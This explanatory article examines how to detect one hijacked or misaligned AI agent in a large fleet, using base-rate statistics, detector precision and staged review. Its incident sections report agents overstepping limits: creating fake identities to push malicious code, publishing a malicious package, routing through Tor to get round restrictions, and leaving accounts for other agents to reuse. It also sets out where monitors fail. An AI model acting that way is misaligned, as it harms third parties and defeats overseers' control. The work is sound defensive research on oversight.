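# Detecting one compromised or misaligned agent in a large fleet of autonomous agents

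## What it means for one agent in a fleet to deviate

In a fleet of autonomous agents that answer to one overseer, an agent deviates when it stops doing what the overseer intends. Robot engineers have to detect such agents among drones, carmakers among connected vehicles, and security teams among an office's accounts and computers. Companies have recently begun to face the same problem with AI programs that work unattended. Detection is difficult mainly because only one agent among thousands has gone wrong, and on any given day many of the others look odd for innocent reasons.

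Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI agent sessions a day. Each session is one run of a language-model program that uses tools to complete a task, such as reading email, querying a customer database or editing code. One session, whose task is to answer a supplier's query, opens an attached document in which an outsider has hidden instructions. The agent follows them and begins sending customer records to an address that the company does not own. The other 99,999 sessions continue to do what their users wanted.

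This attack is usually called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, and some families of attack worked across several models and kinds of task. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks too. The contestants were trying to cause hijacking, so none of this shows how often it happens in ordinary work, and the figure of one session in 100,000 is an assumption.

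An agent is anything that chooses its own next steps towards a task, such as a drone, a driverless car or a language-model program. In an office network, the closest equivalent is an account used by a person or a machine. A fleet is a set of agents that do similar or related work under one overseer. The overseer is whoever or whatever can inspect and stop the agents, such as a control room, a security team or another program.

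### Four kinds of odd agent

Suppose the company's security team notices a session in which an agent has read 4,000 customer records in ten minutes. The agent may be faulty, repeating a query with every customer number it can find because its search tool returns an empty page. It may be compromised, as in the case of the poisoned document. It may be misaligned, meaning that training, not an outsider, gave it aims or habits its overseer did not want, such as grabbing all the data within reach to finish a task. Or it may be working properly because an auditor asked for a complete count. The agent deviates in the first three cases but not in the fourth, though all four can look the same in a log of database queries.

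The same four explanations compete wherever there is a fleet:

| Fleet | Faulty | Compromised | Misaligned | Sound, on unusual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | A bad compass sends a drone off its line | An outsider's radio commands draw a drone out of the search area | A learned controller keeps to easy ground because training rewarded area covered | A drone leaves formation to relay signals for a distant one |
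| Road vehicles | A dirty sensor makes a car brake for nothing | An intruder makes a car broadcast a crash that never happened | A learned driving policy rolls over stop lines because training rewarded short trips | A car crosses the centre line to get round a fallen tree |
| Office network | A backup program with a wrong setting copies one folder all night | A thief logs in with a stolen password and downloads contracts | An employee copies client lists before joining a competitor | An accountant opens hundreds of old files for a tax inspection |
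| AI agents | A broken tool leads an agent to send one invoice 400 times | Hidden text in a document leads an agent to send out customer records | An agent invents false identities to get its code accepted | An agent attacks the company's own server because the security team ordered a test |

The employee is an imperfect analogy for the agent, since nobody trained the employee's aims into them. But the overseer is in much the same position in both cases, because the credentials are valid, there is no intruder to find, and only the purpose is wrong.

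Most of these cases are invented, but the one involving false identities is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left them with access to the open internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

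No outsider had interfered with that agent, so "misaligned" is the natural label, but it does not fit perfectly. In a number of runs, UK AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that the exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. This error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed. UK AISI also had not told the agents to leave strangers alone; with earlier models, it had not been clear that this instruction was needed. An agent can therefore deviate without breaking any written rule, which is why the definition depends on what the overseer intends.

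The line between compromised and misaligned blurs when something from outside an agent's task changes its behavior but comes from another member of the fleet. In the same exercise, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

### Scoring a detector

A detector is any rule, program or human reviewer that looks at a fleet's activity and flags part of it as suspect. The company could test one by hijacking 100 sessions on purpose, mixing them with 9,900 sound ones and counting the flags. A plausible result might look like this:

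| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound sessions that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are hijacked, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the alarms are therefore wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. Precision would be lower still in the company's real traffic, because by Bayes's rule it falls as the base rate (the share of all sessions that are hijacked) falls. The base rate is one in 100 in this trial and one in 100,000 in the real traffic.

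A table of counts doesn't show detection delay, the time between the start of a deviation and the alarm or discovery. In the UK AISI case, the delay was about three days: the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and the alarm came on the morning of the 28th. Anthropic reviewed four separate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It found one of them, from January 2026, only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. Both cases would count as successes in the "flagged" column, but detection after seven months is worth very little to a company whose customer records are being stolen.

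The counts also depend on the unit of detection, which is what the overseer judges: an action, a session, an account, an agent or a model. In UK AISI's exercise, investigators catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of seven models. These actions fell in 10 of the runs (8%) and came from two of the seven models (29%). Mythos 5 deviated in nine of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deviated in one of its 35, and the other five models in none. A base rate therefore means little without its unit, and a detector that performs well on one unit may do poorly on another.

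A detector that judges small units of behaviour, such as single actions, can miss harm that develops across many of them. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Mythos 5 tried several email providers, looked for a phone number, registered an account and eventually published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The record contains 1,881 actions. Opening an email account is unremarkable on its own, and a detector that judged each action separately could reasonably pass a large part of the sequence. OpenAI drew a similar lesson after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks: safeguards have to assess what the whole sequence is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. This delays detection, because a detector cannot judge a sequence until a fair amount of it has happened.

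### What the overseer can see

Drones and cars send their overseer positions and radio messages, much of which is self-reported. A drone with a bad compass transmits a wrong position, and a compromised drone can transmit any position its new controller chooses. An office security team has network flows, which record which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed, but usually not the contents. It also has logs of logins and file access, which identify the account but not the person using it. The overseer of AI agents has transcripts, which are full records of each run, including its inputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning.

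The transcript is in principle by far the richest of these, because it includes the agent's running commentary on why it is doing what it does, which no radio log contains. Even so, investigators with complete transcripts have struggled to establish what was wrong with an agent. The clearest example is Anthropic's handling of its own incidents, in which models were told to attack fictional targets in what their prompts described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet. In July 2026 Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation it withdrew that interpretation and judged the behaviour misaligned. In the terms used above, Anthropic reclassified the same agents from "faulty" to "misaligned",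 although the record of what they had done had not changed.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also re-ran the model from just before it committed to the malicious upload, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at around 45%.

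The model's stated belief changed but its conduct did not, which weakens the theory that it made an honest mistake. But when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A model wholly indifferent to real harm would presumably have carried on. The model probably leaned towards whatever conclusion let it continue, and how far it "knew" better remains open.

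In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, UK AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the software project in simulation, adding up to 16 clarifications to the summary from which the model resumed its work. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Part of this finding consists of the model's own answers to questions, and the researchers concede that it is unclear how anyone could verify evidence from the model under investigation. They add that they could not have analysed the incident at all without the model's written reasoning.

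Overseers in other fields have no such reasoning to read. An employee whose account copied a client list can claim that someone stole the password, and when a drone is lost at sea, its log is lost too.

Uncertainty about single cases also makes counts of them uncertain. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 occasions on which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue would look the same if agents that did take such steps had escaped notice. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Because the catalogue includes only cases that came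 to light, it can't be used to estimate a base rate.

### Whether, which, and what to do

An overseer has to determine whether any agent is deviating, which one it is, and what to do about it. These questions require different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

If the company's customer records turn up for sale, the company knows that something leaked them, but not which session was responsible or even on which day. Conversely, a detector can rank all 100,000 sessions every evening by how suspicious they look, but some session will be at the top of the list even when nothing is wrong.

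In the UK AISI case, the three were settled at different times. General security monitoring noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. This answered the first question somewhat by luck, because UK AISI had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran, and the agent happened to use Tor to get round restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change in one run. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, before they had fully answered the second question. Working out which of the 122 runs had deviated took further hours and days of automated scanning and expert reading.

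UK AISI could work in that order because it was halting an experiment. A company that halts 100,000 sessions stops its own business, so it needs a much better idea of which session is at fault before it acts. It may also match its response to the evidence, holding one session for review when the evidence is weak and shutting down a whole service only when it is strong. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise lists human response separately, after four layers of automated monitoring and investigation.

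The right response also depends on the cause. If an agent is faulty, the company has to repair its tool or settings. For the hijacked session, the company has to cut off the connection and then find every other session that opened the same document. A misaligned agent is harder to remove, because a new session normally starts from a copy of the same model, with the same habits. UK AISI ended the runs and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

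## Why most alarms about a rare deviator are false

In the company's trial, one session in 100 was hijacked, and 45% of the alarms were correct. Real traffic is assumed to have only one hijacked session in 100,000. At that rate, Bayes's rule implies that almost all alarms would be false, even from a much better detector.

### From base rate to precision

Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, the detector flags on average *N* × *b* × *d* hijacked ones and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* sound ones. Precision is the hijacked share of all flagged sessions, so *N* cancels:

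precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the company installs a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the trial. Each day it flags on average 0.9 hijacked sessions and about 100 of the 99,999 sound ones. Its precision is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or about 0.9%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of hijacked sessions for each sound one:

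odds after an alarm = odds before it × (*d* / *f*)

The fraction *d* / *f* is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier an alarm is from a hijacked session than from a sound one. Here it is 900, so an alarm raises the odds that the session is hijacked from 1:99,999 to about 1:111. The alarm is strong evidence of hijacking, but the session is still probably sound.

For half of all alarms to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be 99,999. With a detection rate of 90%, that requires a false positive rate of about nine in a million. Catching every hijacked session would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it.

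### Axelsson's calculation

Computer security researchers ran into this problem with programs that scan logs for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain traces of an intrusion. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

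| Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 2% |

The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson expected that officer to stop caring about alarms well before precision fell to 2%, and concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. On these assumptions, the false positive rate has to be around one in 100,000 events.

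In the 1999 paper, Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep false alarms to a tolerable rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions. Axelsson was slightly less pessimistic in the longer 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors produced false alarms at ten to 1,000 times the tolerable rate, and those that flagged anything unusual did worst. A few came close to the target, though Axelsson doubted that the test traffic was varied enough to provoke the false alarms of a real network. Axelsson also acknowledged that the numbers of intrusions and records were assumptions.

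Applied to a fleet, the argument runs:

1. Deviating agents are rare.
2. The false positive rates of detectors are not correspondingly small.
3. There are few people to review the alarms.
4. So most alarms are false, and reviewers come to ignore them.

When deviators are rare and detectors make mistakes, most alarms are false. The shortage of reviewers matters only for the claim that people stop paying attention to alarms.

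### How rare deviators are

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alert logs from the security centre of a US supercomputing facility, data that outsiders seldom see. The centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, a period in which the centre confirmed 11 successful attacks. About one alert in 10,000 was related to a successful attack, a precision of 0.01%.

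Most of the other alerts came from rules that worked correctly. In the data from 2020 onwards, at least 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation, such as a security firm probing the network under contract. Another 27% recorded real attacks that failed. Whether those count as false alarms depends on what the overseer wants to know. The same question arises when an AI agent reads a poisoned document but ignores the instructions in it.

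An overseer can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing which unit to monitor and in which situations. Suppose only 1,000 of the company's 100,000 sessions open a document from an unknown sender, and hijacking can happen only in those. If the company runs its detector on those sessions alone, the base rate is one in 1,000, false alarms fall to one a day and precision rises to 47%. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 deviated in nine of 43 runs. At that base rate, more than 99% of alarms from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 900 would have been correct, if the detector kept that ratio in such an unusual setting.

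However, narrowing the search would make the company miss a misaligned agent in the 99,000 sessions that it no longer checks, because such an agent can misbehave without a poisoned document. Restricting the detector to sessions that contain documents from strangers will also improve precision by less than the calculation suggests if the detector already raises its score for such documents, because the calculation would count the same clue twice.

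Judging single actions instead of whole sessions can also make the arithmetic worse. If each session has 50 actions and the hijacked one has five bad ones, only one action in a million is bad, so the detector needs a correspondingly lower false positive rate. Axelsson admitted that he had rather avoided this issue by fixing the unit at ten records. In a fleet where nobody has measured the base rate, "one in 100,000" is best treated as an assumption for testing whether a detector could cope with rare deviation. A single poisoned document that reached 500 sessions on the same day would temporarily raise the precision of the company's detector to about 82% by raising the base rate.

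### How small false positive rates are

Published detectors for AI agents have false-alarm rates far above nine in a million. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Its precision was about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of runs were rogue, and the paper presents this as the figure for realistic base rates. In the company's traffic, the same judge would raise about 5,600 false alarms a day.

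Test sets in this field usually contain many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. One of them ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 88% of the time. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were hijacked, or about 12 false alarms for each true one, and 0.4% when 0.1% were hijacked.

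They also found that precision depended heavily on which sound sessions were included. At the same 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary sound sessions and 3.9% against sound sessions chosen because they looked suspicious. A fleet of agents that do security work or bulk data exports will therefore produce more false alarms than a fleet that books meetings, even if the same number of agents go wrong.

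The next table applies published rates to 100,000 sessions, one of which is hijacked. AlignmentCheck is a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | False alarms a day | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 5,600 | 1 in 5,900 |
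| Model of tool-call sequences, Abbasi and colleagues | 68.2% | 4.5% | 15 | 4,500 | 1 in 6,600 |
| AlignmentCheck run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Abbasi and colleagues | 88.3% | 3.8% | 23 | 3,800 | 1 in 4,300 |
| The company's assumed detector | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 1 in 112 |

The row for AlignmentCheck is its better result. On a second benchmark it flagged 31% of the sound sessions.

Filters that look for injected instructions in the text an agent reads also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated in *PIDS-Bench* that the precision of their best filter would drop from 89% to 7% if attacks fell from ten in every 100 inputs to one in every 1,000. An overseer can usually reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more real cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the 22 language models it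 tested as monitors.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) identified four injection detectors that did much better, keeping false positives near zero on two agent benchmarks while catching more than half of the attacks on each. But a near-zero benchmark result is weak evidence about rates this small. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* sound sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below nine in a million would therefore take more than 330,000 sound sessions without a false alarm.

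Live traffic can supply numbers on that scale. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The system refused 0.05% of production queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, half the 0.1% assumed for the example company's detector. Detecting jailbreaks is different from detecting hijacked agents, but the result suggests that 0.1% is achievable. That rate is still more than 50 times too high for half of the alarms to be correct.

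### Who reads the alarms

The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had nine security staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with many of them, but about 13,000 a day remained that might need human attention, or more than 1,400 for each member of staff. The network monitor also missed four of the 11 successful attacks, which account owners or other parties discovered.

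Axelsson had no computer security experiments showing whether people start to ignore alarms that are mostly false, and relied on studies of power stations and mills. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm* (2023) later tested this on 52 volunteers, many of them students, who judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

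The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group. But the groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. If anything, participants were too cautious rather than indifferent, and one reported escalating doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. The study contrasts this with Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on phishing emails, which found a drop in detection only when 99% of the signals were false. The study also lasted only an hour in a computer lab, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers behave after months on the job. The claim that reviewers stop looking is plausible at a precision of 0.9%, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

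A stronger objection to the premise about reviewers is that they could be models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of machine review by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model reads and the number it writes by their respective prices, which differ roughly tenfold between large and small models. If each alarm's transcript has 50,000 tokens and reading costs $3 per million tokens, reading the transcripts for all 100 alarms costs $15 a day. A person who spent 20 minutes on each would need 33 hours.

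So the shortage of reviewers is less of an obstacle than it was in 1999. But a model that reviews alarms is another detector with its own false positive rate, and how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first detector.

### Testing in stages

Suppose the reviewing model has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the ratios multiply:

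Before any test: 1 to 99,999
After the first alarm: × 900, or about 1 to 111
After the second alarm: × 90, or about 0.81 to 1

On an average day, 0.81 hijacked sessions and one sound session now reach a person, so precision is 45%. The company detects 81% of hijacked sessions instead of 90%, but has 99% fewer false alarms.

Independence here means that the second detector is no more likely to flag sessions the first one flagged than sessions it didn't, both among sound sessions and among hijacked ones. This condition is hard to meet because the 100 sound sessions that set off the first detector are the unusual ones, such as an auditor's request to count every customer, and they may well be more likely to set off the second detector too.

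Suppose the reviewing model flags 90 of those 100 sound sessions and, when the company tests it on the remaining sound sessions, another 910. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%. But among sessions that the first detector has already flagged, it flags 90% of the hijacked ones and 90% of the sound ones, so its likelihood ratio there is 1. Precision stays at 0.9%, and the company loses a tenth of its true alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reach the same conclusion for automated security testing. They find that a second stage multiplies the likelihood ratios, but that two stages are no better than one once their errors correlate.

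Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. In general, *k* judges with an average correlation *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes, or about 2.2 in this case. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

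*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither experiment involved hijacked agents, so the correlations may differ for them. A second stage seems more likely to help if it uses different evidence instead of having another model read the same transcript. For example, the company could check whether the address receiving the records belongs to a known customer, or ask the auditor whether the request was genuine.

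Staging also saves compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system whose first stage used little compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that used more. The whole system added about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier single-stage design. AI developers also search real transcripts in several stages.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

A precision of 0.9% sounds useless, but whether the company should act on such an alarm depends on what it would do and what is at stake. Acting pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost of disturbing a sound session:

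act if odds after the alarm > cost of a false intervention / cost of a missed deviator

If pausing a session and having someone review it costs $20, and losing the customer records would cost $1 million, the threshold is 1 to 50,000. The odds after an alarm are 1 to 111, so the company should pause every session its detector flags. It will spend about $2,000 a day on false alarms, which is little compared with the loss it avoids. Taking the whole service offline would cost $100,000, which raises the threshold to 1 to 10, so it would take two independent alarms to justify it.

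*Removable Defects* (2026) identifies this as Chow's rule, after work from 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. It concludes that the right alarm threshold depends on the stakes, so an overseer must be able to change it as the stakes change. Axelsson's demand for a precision of around one half makes sense for a single officer who must investigate each alarm at length, but it is far too strict where a pause is automatic and causes little disruption.

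The rule assumes that an intervention arrives in time to prevent the loss, and that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. The second assumption is doubtful once alarms reach users. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that a false positive takes an analyst a few minutes, but a notice that a user must acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. According to the paper, a detector that does this constantly loses that person's trust within a day. The paper offers this as a design principle and doesn't measure it.

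The company can also wait and watch before it acts. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait after an intrusion alarm. They calculated the optimal wait with dynamic programming, which finds the best current choice by accounting for the value of the later choices it leaves open. Because the optimal policy is hard to apply, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. In their simulations, it behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

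Waiting helps if later behaviour brings new evidence, but the auditor's session will keep looking odd for the same innocent reason. Waiting also gives a real thief more time. An office intruder may use a stolen account for weeks, but a hijacked agent can send out the customer records in minutes, so the company would do better to pause the session while it gathers evidence. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies the related problem of when to pay for human judgement on top of AI scores, and constructs a policy whose cost approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted error rates shrink towards zero.

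Some interventions need no alarm. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) shows that even with perfect detectors, responding at the intermediate stages of an intrusion can be worse in the long run than occasionally resetting the system. Its model also allows resets before any detection. For AI agents, the equivalent would be ending long sessions on a schedule and starting new ones without the old documents and messages. That would limit how long a hijacking could last but wouldn't help with a misaligned model.

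## How fleet size and observation time change the test

When deviation is rare, the company needs a very strict alarm threshold, and some deviating agents may score too low to set off an alarm. The number missed depends on how widely the scores of sound agents vary, how many agents there are, and how long the company can watch each one.

### The strangest of many sound agents

Suppose the company scores every agent on how odd its behaviour is, and the scores of sound agents are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will average about 2.5 among 100 sound agents, 3.9 among 10,000, and 4.9 among a million. It rises because a larger fleet has more chances to produce an extreme score, even though its agents behave no worse.

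The maximum score grows slowly with fleet size because the normal curve falls steeply. Out of *N* sound agents, roughly *N* × e^(−*x*²/2) score above *x*, ignoring smaller factors, and this number drops to one when *x* = √(2 ln *N*). *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses this value as the level that sound agents' scores almost never exceed by much. It is 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 for the three fleets, slightly above the true average maximums.

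An overseer who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across the fleet can allow each agent a false-alarm chance of 5% divided by *N*, the number of agents. This rule, the Bonferroni correction, gives the thresholds below. The last column assumes that a deviating agent's observations average 0.2 standard deviations higher than a sound agent's.

| Agents | Threshold (standard deviations) | Observations per agent for 90% detection |
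|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 210 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 810 |
| 100,000 | 4.89 | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 1,090 |

Random variation partly cancels out over repeated observations, so after *m* of them the deviating agent's combined score averages 0.2 × √*m*. To exceed the threshold *t* nine times out of ten, that average has to be 1.28 above it:

*m* = ((*t* + 1.28) / 0.2)²

Under these assumptions, detecting one compromised or misaligned agent in a fleet 10,000 times larger takes only about twice as many observations of each agent.

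Observing an agent over several runs could make detection much more likely. If the underlying scores of the language-model judge in *StepShield* were normally distributed, its detection and false positive rates would put the average rogue run about 3.3 standard deviations above the average sound one. At the threshold for 100,000 agents, the judge would catch about 5% of rogue runs. But if an agent deviated in the same way in four runs, and the judge's errors were independent, the combined score would exceed the threshold about 95% of the time.

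### Heavy tails, shared noise and single acts

Counts of files, messages or records often have a heavy tail, so extreme values are far more common than the normal curve predicts. Suppose the share of sound sessions that read more than *x* customer records is (10 / *x*)², so one in 100 reads more than 100 records and one in 10,000 reads more than 1,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold must be about 450 records for 100 sessions, 4,500 for 10,000 and 45,000 for a million. From 100 sessions to a million, the threshold rises by a factor of 100, compared with 1.6 for a normally distributed measure.

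A session that reads 4,000 records would stand out among 100 sessions but not among 10,000. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that if the density of a quantity falls as *x* to the power −α, the largest of *n* values grows as *n* to the power 1/(α − 1). In this example, α is 3, so the largest value grows with the square root of the fleet size.

Heavy tails also reduce the benefit of longer observation. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, when the share of values above *x* falls more slowly than 1/*x*², the largest of *N* values grows faster than √*N*, so a single huge export can outweigh small differences accumulated over a long time. The company can avoid this by scoring the logarithm of the record count, which has a much lighter tail. That would help it notice an agent that regularly takes 50% more than it should, but not one that takes 4,000 records once.

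The tail of sound agents' scores is also hard to estimate. For a million agents, the threshold is a score that one sound agent in 20 million would exceed. Few overseers have enough observations of sound agents to check this threshold directly, so they have to extrapolate from less extreme scores.

Some sound agents also have permanently unusual jobs. Suppose sound agents' long-run averages vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. However long the company watches, a deviating agent with an average of 0.2 will be only two standard deviations from the centre, and in a fleet of a million, about 23,000 sound agents would have higher averages. More observations help only if the company compares each agent with the right baseline.

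Bonferroni's correction remains valid when agents' scores are dependent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. It may be stricter than necessary, though. Shared noise can also help the overseer. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) points out that perfectly correlated noise is constant across locations and therefore easy to remove. Suppose a slow database makes the whole fleet look odd at the same time, causing three quarters of the variance in the scores. Subtracting the fleet's average halves the standard deviation, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations becomes one of 0.4 and the company needs only a quarter as many observations. However, copies of one model can also share a fault, which subtracting the average would hide.

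The most serious difficulty for the company is that a hijacked session may take only one harmful action. If all 50 actions in a session are slightly odd, an average shift of 0.87 standard deviations per action is enough for 90% detection among 100,000 sessions. But if only one action is harmful, it has to be about 44 standard deviations from normal to be detected from the session's average.

The company would do much better to judge each action separately. That means five million tests a day instead of 100,000, but the threshold rises only from 4.89 to 5.61, and the harmful action needs to be only 6.9 standard deviations from the mean. That is still demanding, and waiting longer doesn't make it easier to meet. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is unlikely for individual actions.

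### Limiting the share of false alarms

Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% is a strict standard for an overseer who expects to find many deviating agents. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead proposed limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. Their procedure uses each agent's p-value, the chance that a sound agent would score at least as high. For a 5% limit, the overseer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 5% × *k* / *N*, and flags the *k* agents with the smallest p-values.

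Suppose one poisoned document has hijacked 500 of the 100,000 sessions, and all 500 score highly. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can then use a threshold of about 3.5 standard deviations instead of 4.89, and about 25 of its 525 alarms will be false. If only one session is hijacked, its p-value has to be below the Bonferroni threshold of 5% / *N* to raise an alarm, unless other sessions also score highly. When every session is sound, any alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false alarm, as Benjamini and Hochberg noted.

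The method therefore helps detect an outbreak but does little to detect the company's one bad session in 100,000. Neither standard takes into account how much harm a false alarm or a missed theft does. Where a pause does little harm and a missed theft does a lot, the company should tolerate far more false alarms than either standard allows.

### Detecting a minority without identifying it

An overseer can sometimes be confident that a fleet contains deviating agents without knowing which ones they are. Donoho and Jin trace one method for this to a story that the statistician John Tukey told students in 1976. In the story, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, and called this "higher criticism".

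Donoho and Jin extended the idea to all significance levels *a* up to some limit. If *S*(*a*) is the share of *n* scores that are significant at level *a*, their statistic is the largest value of

√*n* × (*S*(*a*) − *a*) / √(*a* × (1 − *a*))

One simulation had a million scores, of which 1,000 came from deviating agents and averaged 2.04 standard deviations higher than the rest. About 23 of the 999,000 sound agents would be expected to score above 4.07, twice the shift. About 21 of the deviating agents would too, which nearly doubles the count and puts it more than four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. This gives the overseer good evidence that something is wrong, but about half of the agents above 4.07 are sound, and 98% of the deviating agents score below it.

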